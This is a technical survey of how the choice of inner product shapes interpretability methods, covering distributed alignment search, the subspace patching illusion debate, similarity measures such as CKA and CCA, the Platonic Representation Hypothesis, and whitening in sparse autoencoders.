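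Their introductory example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). An algorithm that stores the two inputs as separate variables should answer "true" when its first variable is replaced with the source's value. But copying the first hidden value from the source run into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If the researcher instead rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

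DAS learns this rotation by gradient descent. Let R be an orthogonal matrix and D a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. The patched activation is

Rᵀ[DRh_s + (I − D)Rh_b] = h_b + RᵀDRd

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R until the patched model gives the answers the algorithm predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out patches that produce the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues reached 100 percent on two tasks, one of which was judging whether a sentence follows from another that differs by one word.

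The matrix RᵀDR is a Euclidean projection, so DAS assumes that each variable lies in a subspace perpendicular to the others and to everything the algorithm leaves out. Later work has mostly kept this assumption. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, but still uses an orthogonal matrix, and the benchmark *MIB* (2025) runs DAS with orthogonal vectors. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) uses only orthogonal maps and notes that they let a researcher change one subspace without affecting the values in the others, though any invertible matrix allows this. Orthogonality adds the constraint that each coordinate's readout and displacement are the same list of numbers, which is the Euclidean conversion again.

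Rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model only rotates R, the matrix that DAS learns, so DAS can do equally well in every equivalent version of the model. But this doesn't cause the model to store its variables at right angles.

### Learning the inner product along with the subspace

If an invertible matrix X replaces the rotation R, the patch adds X⁻¹DXd. The matrix X⁻¹DX is the general formula for P when G = XᵀX and the columns of U are the columns of X⁻¹ that D selects. Learning X therefore means learning both a subspace and an inner product.

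Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested orthogonal and general linear maps on small recurrent networks that see a number of tokens and must then produce the same number. They compared two algorithms. One keeps a single count that rises while the tokens arrive and falls during the response. The other keeps two rising counts and stops when they are equal. For one version of the task, orthogonal maps gave fairly low accuracy on both algorithms. General linear maps raised it above 95 percent on both, even though the algorithms work differently.

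The first algorithm's count is the difference between the second algorithm's two counts, so a flexible linear map can extract either set of variables from the same activations. Linear maps didn't fit everything, and a third algorithm reached only 72 and 89 percent accuracy in the two versions of the task. But their extra freedom made high accuracy weaker evidence for any particular algorithm. The researchers found that orthogonal maps worked better in wider networks, and suggested that variables are more likely to be perpendicular in more dimensions. If so, requiring orthogonality may reduce accuracy less in large language models, though they didn't test any.

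Nonlinear maps are even less constrained. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can produce every output. It shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

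Sutter and colleagues could often learn such a map in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The algorithm they tested stores which of the two names is repeated. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm fit randomly initialized models perfectly on held-out examples, although these models can't do the task. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. On another task with a smaller network, even the nonlinear map couldn't match an algorithm that copies one of the inputs, apparently because the map was too small.

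These results support limiting what the map can learn, but they aren't evidence for the Euclidean inner product over another fixed one. A researcher could whiten the activations first and then learn a rotation, which gives G = Σ⁻¹ and has as many free parameters as ordinary DAS. Neither paper compares the two methods. That comparison would show whether orthogonal maps succeed because the variables are perpendicular or only because the search is restricted.

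### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues argue that even an orthogonal patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes the hidden vector h = (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, so x reaches the output through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so they call that coordinate causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

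The activations for inputs x and x′ differ by (x′ − x)(1, 0, 1), so a Euclidean patch along (1, 1, 0) from x′ into x adds ½(x′ − x)(1, 1, 0). This changes the output by x′ − x, just as replacing the signal would, but leaves h₃ unchanged. The output changes because the patch uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected coordinate to change the dormant one.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names into the residual stream, and later heads read it. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average drop in the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. A drop above 100 percent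 means the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

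The MLP has 3,072 hidden dimensions but writes to only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. With so many disconnected directions, activations for the prompts can easily differ along some of them. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from all later layers, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect the three main heads that read the signal. They also found directions in the MLP that worked after they replaced its weights with random matrices. This is strong evidence that a successful patch there doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

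### What a different metric would change

The illusion depends on using one vector as both readout and displacement, so the choice of G affects how strong it can be. Let a be a disconnected direction and b a dormant one, each with Euclidean length 1, and suppose they are orthogonal under G and the two prompts differ by ca. The best mixture of a and b moves the activation along b by

(c/2) · (length of a under G) / (length of b under G)

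When G is the identity, this is c/2, and the best mixture has equal parts of each, as Makelov and colleagues prove. In GPT-2 Small, the disconnected part of the MLP direction had length 0.65 and the remaining part had length 0.75, which is close to an equal split. If G is the inverse covariance and a and b are principal components, the ratio of lengths becomes the standard deviation along b divided by the standard deviation along a. Activations barely vary along a dormant direction, so whitening would make the illusion much weaker.

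It can also reject directions that do carry the signal. The next table uses the earlier network that copies x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The last column uses the covariance damped with 0.01 times the identity.

| Direction patched | Effect with G = identity | Effect with inverse covariance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the illusory direction | 100% | 0.7% |
| (0, 0, 1), the signal coordinate h₃ | 100% | 1.0% |
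| (1, 0, 1), the direction in which activations vary | 100% | 100% |

In natural activations, h₃ never changes without h₁ changing too, so the whitened patch treats both of the first two directions as unnatural. Whitening tests whether a direction matches the variation in the data, but the question about h₃ is which part of that variation the output uses, and neither inner product is enough to test both.

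### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They point out that, across inputs, activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation can have a large disconnected part. The direction (1, 0, 1) in the toy network is an example, since half of its squared length lies in h₁.

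Their main calculation is less convincing. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to h₃ by removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They report that patching along this vector keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so the true signal would be classified as an illusion. But they use the vector in a formula meant for vectors of length 1. Once the vector is rescaled to length 1, patching along it recovers 100 percent of the effect, although they predict an even larger loss in a footnote to the reply. Patching along the illusory direction also recovers 100 percent after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

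The test relies on an inner product because the weights determine which directions are disconnected, but not how to split a vector into a disconnected part and a remainder. Comparing a direction with the whole activation avoids this choice on one side of the comparison, since swapping the whole activation leaves no remainder. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the MLP's whole activation doesn't push the model toward the other name. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could instead contain two real signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely, partly because random weights also produce such directions.

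The rest of the dispute is about experimental design. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2 percent of predictions a null result, and note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component can matter even if it doesn't flip the prediction alone. In a second experiment, they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction overfits its one pair and shows only that the patched model returns the source's answer. This criticism is fair and applies under any inner product.

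The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues also found accuracies of about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues' advice is practical whatever one calls the effect. They recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and checking the result with other experiments.

### Patches outside the natural range

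A patch can produce activations that no real input would, for example by activating a dormant direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such activations are common. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that patching individual coordinates eventually produces points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. In tests on language models, differences of means, reconstructions by sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS all produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one.

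Such a difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. But Grant and colleagues also build a small network in which adding a difference of means changes the answer from class B to class A, as intended, by switching on a hidden unit that is off for every natural example of either class. In an extended version, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. Adding a difference of means requires no inner product, so choosing a better one would not have prevented either problem.

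They propose training DAS with an extra penalty that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, subspaces trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes. The penalty measures closeness by Euclidean distance and cosine, so it also depends on a choice of inner product. In an anisotropic space, it mostly corrects errors along high-variance directions and can barely penalize a shift that is small in Euclidean distance but many standard deviations long. Mahalanobis distance would penalize such shifts more, which matters most for dormant directions, where natural activations hardly vary.

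## Measures of similarity between representations

Researchers use cosines and Euclidean distances to judge whether a model represents two inputs similarly, and whether two models represent the same inputs similarly. A poorly chosen inner product can reverse the conclusion of either comparison.

### Cosine similarity and dominant dimensions

The cosine between two activations u and v is a sum with one term for each coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so researchers can measure how much each coordinate contributes. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that almost any two words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine near 1. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine across 500,000 random pairs of tokens was 0.885, and three coordinates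 contributed 97 percent of it. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6 percent of the average cosine.

The coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity vary a great deal between representations. If their values were large but constant, they would raise every cosine by a similar amount and leave the ranking of pairs mostly intact, and subtracting the mean would remove them. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23 percent of the variance in the old ones. When they deleted one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the figure was 3 percent. The pairs that looked most similar before the deletion were therefore mostly different from those that looked most similar after it.

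The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The result held even though zeroing greatly changes a coordinate whose typical value is far from zero (180 in one case in XLNet).

To correct this, they subtracted the mean and standardized each coordinate, and the cosines then matched human judgments of word similarity more closely. Dividing by the standard deviations amounts to choosing a diagonal G with entries 1/σᵢ². Standardizing works because the extreme values are in a few coordinates. In a rotated copy of the model, it would correct much less of the problem, while full whitening would give the same cosines in both models.

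The effect of standardizing on cosine similarity depends on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked cosines from Llama 2 before and after standardizing. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 for English phrases in natural sentences and 0.65 for phrases in neutral sentences.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

A cosine between activations from two different models has no meaning, because the models' coordinates are unrelated and may differ in number. Researchers instead run both models on the same n inputs and compare the two sets of activations. Let X be the n-by-p matrix whose rows are one model's activations, and Y the corresponding matrix for the other model, both with the column means subtracted.

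Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose, compares the models' inner products between inputs. For inner products G_X and G_Y, these form the n-by-n matrices

K = XG_XXᵀ and L = YG_YYᵀ

CKA is the cosine similarity between K and L, with each matrix flattened into a vector. Both matrices have one row and one column per input, so the two models' coordinates don't need to correspond. Linear CKA uses the identity matrix for both G_X and G_Y.

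Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a readout of each model so that the two correlate as strongly as possible across inputs, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average squared correlation. Because CCA searches over every readout, no invertible change of coordinates affects it. Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA is CKA with both sides whitened. If G_X and G_Y are the inverse covariances of the two models' activations, the cosine between K and L equals the average squared canonical correlation when the models have equal width, and differs from it by a fixed factor otherwise.

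In the table, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values, and Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) is the whitened version of X.

| Measure | Formula | Changes of coordinates that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling |
| CCA | ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / (smaller width) | any invertible linear map |
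| SVCCA | CCA on the leading principal components | as for CKA, and other maps only if they preserve the retained subspace |
| Squared Procrustes distance | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_* | rotation, reflection |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | correlation between the two models' tables of dissimilarities between inputs | depends on the dissimilarity |

The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit another as closely as possible. SVCCA drops low-variance components before running CCA, to reduce noise. Yao and colleagues note that SVCCA loses CCA's invariance at this step, because ranking the components requires an inner product. RSA, which comes from neuroscience, compares tables of pairwise dissimilarities. If the dissimilarity is squared Euclidean distance and researchers center the rows and columns of each table, the cosine between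 the tables equals linear CKA.

### A case where CCA and CKA disagree

Let a, b and c be three uncorrelated features of the inputs, each with variance 1. Suppose one model represents an input as (3a, b). The table compares this model with two others.

| Other model | CCA | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 3b): same features, different scales | 1 | 0.22 | 8 |
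| (3a, c): one shared feature | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2 |

CCA ranks (a, 3b) as the closer match, because every readout of one model is available in the other. CKA ranks (3a, c) as the closer match, because the shared feature a accounts for 90 percent of each model's variance. If uᵢ and wⱼ are the principal components' values across inputs, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ and μⱼ are their variances, then

- CCA is proportional to the sum of (uᵢᵀwⱼ)² over all pairs of components.
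- CKA is proportional to the sum of λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀwⱼ)², so its weights are products of variances.

Two models can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 even if one lacks a feature that the other has. If b marked deceptive answers and a developer relied on the high score to move a deception probe from (3a, b) to (3a, c), the probe would detect nothing. A low score can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a low linear CKA, because rescaling or duplicating features changes the score.

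Both measures can also be interpreted in terms of probes. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) cite a result by Harvey and colleagues (2024) that ‖K − L‖ measures the average difference between signals decoded from the two systems over random tasks. To see why, we can give each input a random label of +1 or −1 and collect the labels in a vector z. When the classes are balanced, the difference of class means is proportional to Xᵀz. Used as a probe with inner product G_X, this difference gives the inputs scores proportional to XG_XXᵀz = Kz. The average of (Kz)ᵀ(Lz) over random labels is the sum of the products of matching entries of K and L, which is the numerator of CKA. Linear CKA therefore measures how well difference-of-means probes for random labels agree across models. Whitened CKA, and so CCA, does the same for LDA probes.

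### Too few inputs for full linear invariance

LDA probes can fit any labels z when there are more dimensions than inputs. The probes from both models then reproduce z exactly, so they agree perfectly whatever the models have learned. Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general version. If X and Y represent the same n inputs in at least n dimensions, and both have rank n, then some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y. A measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same similarity to any third representation, so it would not distinguish an untrained network from a trained one. Whitening causes the same problem when the vocabulary is small relative to the number of dimensions.

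One could use more inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues also object to making a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps. Networks trained from different random starts have similar leading principal components, and gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, so the scale of a direction carries information. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalization, a common training step, applies an invertible linear map that changes how a network behaves, so a measure should arguably detect such maps. In a model with RMSNorm, linear CKA ignores exactly the changes to the residual stream that can be made without affecting the model's outputs. For attention values, CCA on a large sample is safer, because two equivalent models can have different CKA scores.

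Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the corresponding layer of another network was the most similar.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (two versions) | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| CCA (two versions) | 1.4% and 10.6% |

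The result is often cited in favor of CKA, but it is less relevant to language models. In the same paper's test on transformers, every measure did reasonably well, and the squared version of CCA was among the best.

Linear regression, which predicts one model's activations from the other's, whitens only the predicting model's activations. A ridge penalty gives a continuous range of measures by setting G = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ for each model, where Σ is the covariance of its activations. With suitable scaling, λ = 0 gives CCA and a very large λ gives linear CKA. Shrinkage interpolates between LDA and the difference of means in the same way. In the example above, λ = 1 gives scores of 0.85 for the model with different scales and 0.76 for the one with a single shared feature. Reporting the score at several values of λ would show whether an agreement depends on a few high-variance directions.

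### Distances between models and noise whitening

To cluster many models or place them on a map, researchers need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two models that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Williams and colleagues (2021) build such distances, called generalized shape metrics, by choosing a group of transformations to ignore and measuring the difference that remains after the best alignment within that group. Procrustes distance is the shape metric that ignores rotations and reflections. Yao and colleagues argue that the architecture and the claim under test should determine the group, rather than the convenience of the resulting distance.

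Xiong and colleagues study the distance ‖K − L‖ itself, after dividing each matrix by the number of neurons. They prove that its square has an unbiased estimator, while linear CKA and the squared Procrustes distance have none. The estimator's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. They argue only that this distance can be estimated well from small samples, not that it is better in general.

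Another choice of G comes from neuroscience, where an animal's responses to the same image vary from trial to trial. If G is the inverse covariance of this noise, the distance between two images reflects how reliably the recorded neurons distinguish them. A language model has no such noise, because it produces the same activation whenever it processes the same text. Variation among paraphrases could replace it, much as LDA uses variation within a class, but someone would have to decide which differences between paraphrases don't matter.

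The term "whitened RSA" can also refer to RSA that whitens the dissimilarities, not the activations. This corrects for correlations between entries of the dissimilarity table, which arise because many entries share an input. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a finding by Diedrichsen and colleagues that linear CKA is equivalent to this form of RSA under certain conditions. Linear CKA still uses the Euclidean inner product.

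### Chance levels and benchmarks

Even unrelated representations get a positive CKA on a finite sample. Suppose a researcher shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its rows no longer match the other's. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score that remains as

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions that share a model's variance. This formula shows how whitening affects the chance level. With 1,024 inputs and a participation ratio of 50 in both models, the chance level is 0.05. Whitening 768-dimensional activations raises the participation ratio to 768 and the chance level to 0.75. At 1,023 dimensions it reaches 1, which is the degenerate case again.

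In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested similarity measures on synthetic data for which they knew the correct answer. When they drew two sets of activations independently, CKA, CCA, RSA and Procrustes scores all rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. To correct this, they shuffled the inputs 200 times, set the new zero at roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, and rescaled so that perfect similarity stayed at 1. Corrected scores for independent data stayed at zero, and the method still detected a shared signal when they added one.

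Benchmarks with trained networks need another source of ground truth, and ReSi, a large public benchmark, uses the networks' behavior for some of its tests. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), ReSi covers 14 architectures trained on seven datasets of images, text and graphs, with ten random seeds each. The behavioral tests correlate each measure's scores for the 45 pairs of networks in a setting with the pairs' differences in accuracy or output distributions. *From Layers to Networks* stresses that a measure's performance varies greatly between tasks, which is a reason not to use one inner product for every comparison.

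Behavior is also an imperfect standard for judging measures of internal similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that networks with nearly identical representations almost always performed alike, but that networks with quite different representations often did too. A measure can therefore score poorly when tested against behavior because it correctly detects an internal difference that doesn't affect behavior.

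### Comparing models by their predictions

Picozzi avoids the choice of an inner product on activations by comparing predictions. The method takes a set of text prefixes and computes the Fisher–Rao distance between a model's next-token distributions for every pair of prefixes i and j:

d_ij = 2 arccos Σ_y √(P_i(y)P_j(y))

The distance between two prefixes is the length of the shortest path, under the Fisher metric, between the model's next-token distributions for them. Two models are similar to the extent that these distances put the pairs of prefixes in the same order. This is representational similarity analysis (RSA) with the Fisher distance as the dissimilarity, and it works even if the models have different vocabularies.

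Picozzi compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, using the Fisher–Rao distances between each model's predictions for 200 prefixes from Wikipedia text. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. With cosine distances between activations, it was 0.62 at a middle layer and 0.61 at the last. Output agreement was similarly high (0.91) across models with different tokenizers when Picozzi compared predictions of the next byte. Reparameterizing the activations lowered the agreement between models' activations, as Cain's experiments would suggest, but did not change the output comparison.

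The last-layer comparison is more informative because a model's prediction is a function of its last activation. The figures 0.88 and 0.61 therefore describe the same vectors measured in two ways, and the gap can't come from differences between layers. However, the two measurements differ in more than the inner product. Fisher–Rao distance uses the unembedding vectors and the softmax, and its metric changes from point to point. Dominant coordinates can also distort cosines. Repeating the comparison with standardized, whitened and causal inner products would show how much of the gap a better fixed G could close.

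High agreement between models' outputs is strong evidence that they make similar predictions, but only weak evidence that they have similar internals. Models trained to predict similar text should make similar predictions, and Picozzi proves that if their predictions are accurate, their distance tables must agree. Picozzi also trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on synthetic languages. The output geometry changed with the language, as expected, but barely changed with the architecture, even though these networks process text in very different ways.

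The agreement is also limited to relations between prefixes. Models with the same tokenizer often gave substantially different next-token distributions for the same prefix, but these differences were nearly unrelated to which prefixes were close together. An auditor could use this comparison to notice when a new version of a model treats some prompts differently. It wouldn't establish that a probe or steering vector will transfer, because that depends on the activations, and transfer is easier to test directly.

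### Convergence on a common representation

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across vision and language. The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, the researchers found the 10 nearest images in a vision model and the 10 nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. This overlap was larger for more capable language models.

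Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which transformations to ignore. Ignoring all invertible maps makes the evidence nearly trivial. Some of the language models had several times as many dimensions as there were images, so CCA would have given them a perfect score. Ignoring only rotations and reflections would require models to have the same distances between representations, which is unlikely for networks with different widths and objectives. Most published tests use measures that ignore rotations and uniform rescaling, so they assume the Euclidean inner product.

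Gröger and colleagues repeated the study on 204 pairs of vision and language models with their correction for chance. The correlation between similarity and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

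The difference may not be between local and global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. The trees became more alike in more capable models, even after correction. The trend weakened when the lengths of shared links also had to match, and the same happened with neighbors. It weakened again when distances based on the local covariance of the activations replaced Euclidean distances. That test is a useful but incomplete check on the inner product, because the paper still used Euclidean distances to select the neighbors and links. Shi and colleagues add that about 88 percent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the trees provide little evidence about global structure.

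Shi and colleagues also question the correction behind the Aristotelian version. Gröger and colleagues take the highest score over all pairs of layers, so the layers with the highest participation ratios determine the chance level. This level can rise faster with model size than the score does. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues corrected the scores at a fixed layer, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. The LLaMA-1 result comes from only three model sizes, but it is enough to leave global convergence an open question.

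Preprocessing can matter as much. The original protocol clips extreme values and then scales each activation to length 1. With these steps, the correlation between model size and similarity to vision models at the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a family of open language models, was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. Without the clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Whether larger BLOOMZ models look more or less like vision models therefore depends on clipping, even for neighbor overlap, which uses only the ranking of distances.

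The number of inputs also affects neighbor overlap. When Shi and colleagues increased an image set from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap of the 10 nearest neighbors between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice to about 14 times the chance level. Overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the number of images.

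More training data doesn't guarantee that networks with the same architecture will have matching distances between their representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders from different random starts and counted a pair as matching if its CKA was at least 0.99. With plain gradient descent, no pair matched at any sample size, because the initial weights determined how far each direction was stretched. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. Weight decay also made relative distances match in all 96 pairs of image classifiers with a linear final stage, at the larger of two training set sizes. Whether networks converge to the same Euclidean geometry can therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

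## Feature dictionaries

Researchers build feature dictionaries, which are sets of directions in a model's activation space, hoping that each direction corresponds to one concept. They usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs the model's activations. Its loss measures reconstruction error by Euclidean distance, so the choice of inner product affects which concepts enter the dictionary and which remain in the error.

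### How a sparse autoencoder works

Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, a phenomenon called superposition. An SAE therefore learns many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Let these directions v₁, …, v_m be the columns of a matrix D. The encoder turns an activation h into a code f, a list of m numbers, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

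f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of E is a readout and each column of D is a displacement. A sparsity rule keeps most entries of f at zero. ReLU SAEs penalize the sum of the entries, while Top-K SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where λ is zero for a standard Top-K SAE. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts on which its code entry is nonzero.

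### Where the inner product enters

The squared error uses the identity as G. With another inner product it would be (h − ĥ)ᵀG(h − ĥ).

Column lengths also matter. If they were unrestricted, an SAE could double every column and halve every code entry, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Most researchers prevent this by fixing each column's Euclidean length at 1. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead multiplies each code entry in the penalty by its column's length. Either way, the penalty adds up the lengths of the features' contributions, so its scale along each direction depends on G. Top-K SAEs need no penalty, but column lengths still set the scale on which code entries are compared to find the k largest.

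Finally, researchers compare columns by cosine to find near-duplicate features, or to match the features of two SAEs.

### The same codes, ranked differently

Yao and colleagues show that an SAE can compensate exactly when every activation h becomes Ah + t. If the decoder D becomes AD, the encoder E becomes EA⁻¹ and the biases absorb the shift, every code stays the same. But the reconstruction error h − ĥ becomes A(h − ĥ), with squared length (h − ĥ)ᵀAᵀA(h − ĥ). Minimizing squared error in the new coordinates is therefore the same as using the inner product G = AᵀA in the old ones, which differs from the ordinary inner product unless A is a rotation or reflection. The same codes are available in both coordinate systems, but a different dictionary can minimize the loss.

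For example, suppose a common feature adds (2, 0) to half of all activations, and a rare feature independently adds (0, 1) to one in a hundred. The two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.0099. A dictionary with room for only one feature must omit the other. The bias c supplies the mean, so the average error is the variance of the omitted feature's coordinate times the corresponding diagonal entry of G.

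| | G = identity | G = inverse covariance = diag(1, 101) | G = diag(1, 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without the common feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error without the rare feature | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature that a one-entry dictionary keeps | common | either | rare |
| Feature to keep when both are present but k = 1 | common | rare | rare |

The last column could describe a model whose output is 20 times as sensitive to the rare direction. When the dictionary has one entry, whitening produces a tie. It removes the preference for high-variance directions but doesn't distinguish a rare concept from noise. The last row assumes a dictionary that contains both features. On the activation (2, 1), dropping the common feature gives an error of 4 in every column, while dropping the rare one gives an error of 1, 101 or 400, depending on the column.

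### Whitening as preprocessing

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without PCA whitening. Their 40 configurations form 20 matched pairs, 12 with ReLU and 8 with Top-K. They scored the SAEs on the public benchmark SAEBench, where sparse probing measures how well a single feature detects a property. Spurious-correlation removal deletes 20 features linked to a confound, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted perturbation deletes 20 features linked to one class and checks whether probes for other classes still work.

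| Average score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preservation of predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Whitening improved all three interpretability scores for ReLU SAEs. For Top-K SAEs, it improved only sparse probing, and the other two scores did not change significantly. Reconstruction got slightly worse in both. The 372 percent gain the paper reports in targeted perturbation starts from a very low base. On both deletion tests, whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary Top-K SAEs.

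Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so the loss still uses the identity as G and these results don't test a whitened loss. Each whitened SAE has a counterpart in the original coordinates with the same codes and error. Whitening can therefore affect the result only through the scale of the codes, the penalty on them, and the course of training.

The penalty may even work against rare features. If columns have length 1 in whitened coordinates, each code entry measures a contribution in standard deviations. The rare feature's code in the example then rises from 1 to about 10, while the common feature's code stays at 2. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction fell because whitening gives noisy directions as much importance as the rest, but this explanation fits a loss computed in whitened coordinates better than the loss they describe.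 The change of scale can also change how many features are active at the same λ, which could account for some of the ReLU gains. The sparse probing improvement is the most convincing result because it also appeared in Top-K SAEs, where the number of active features is fixed.

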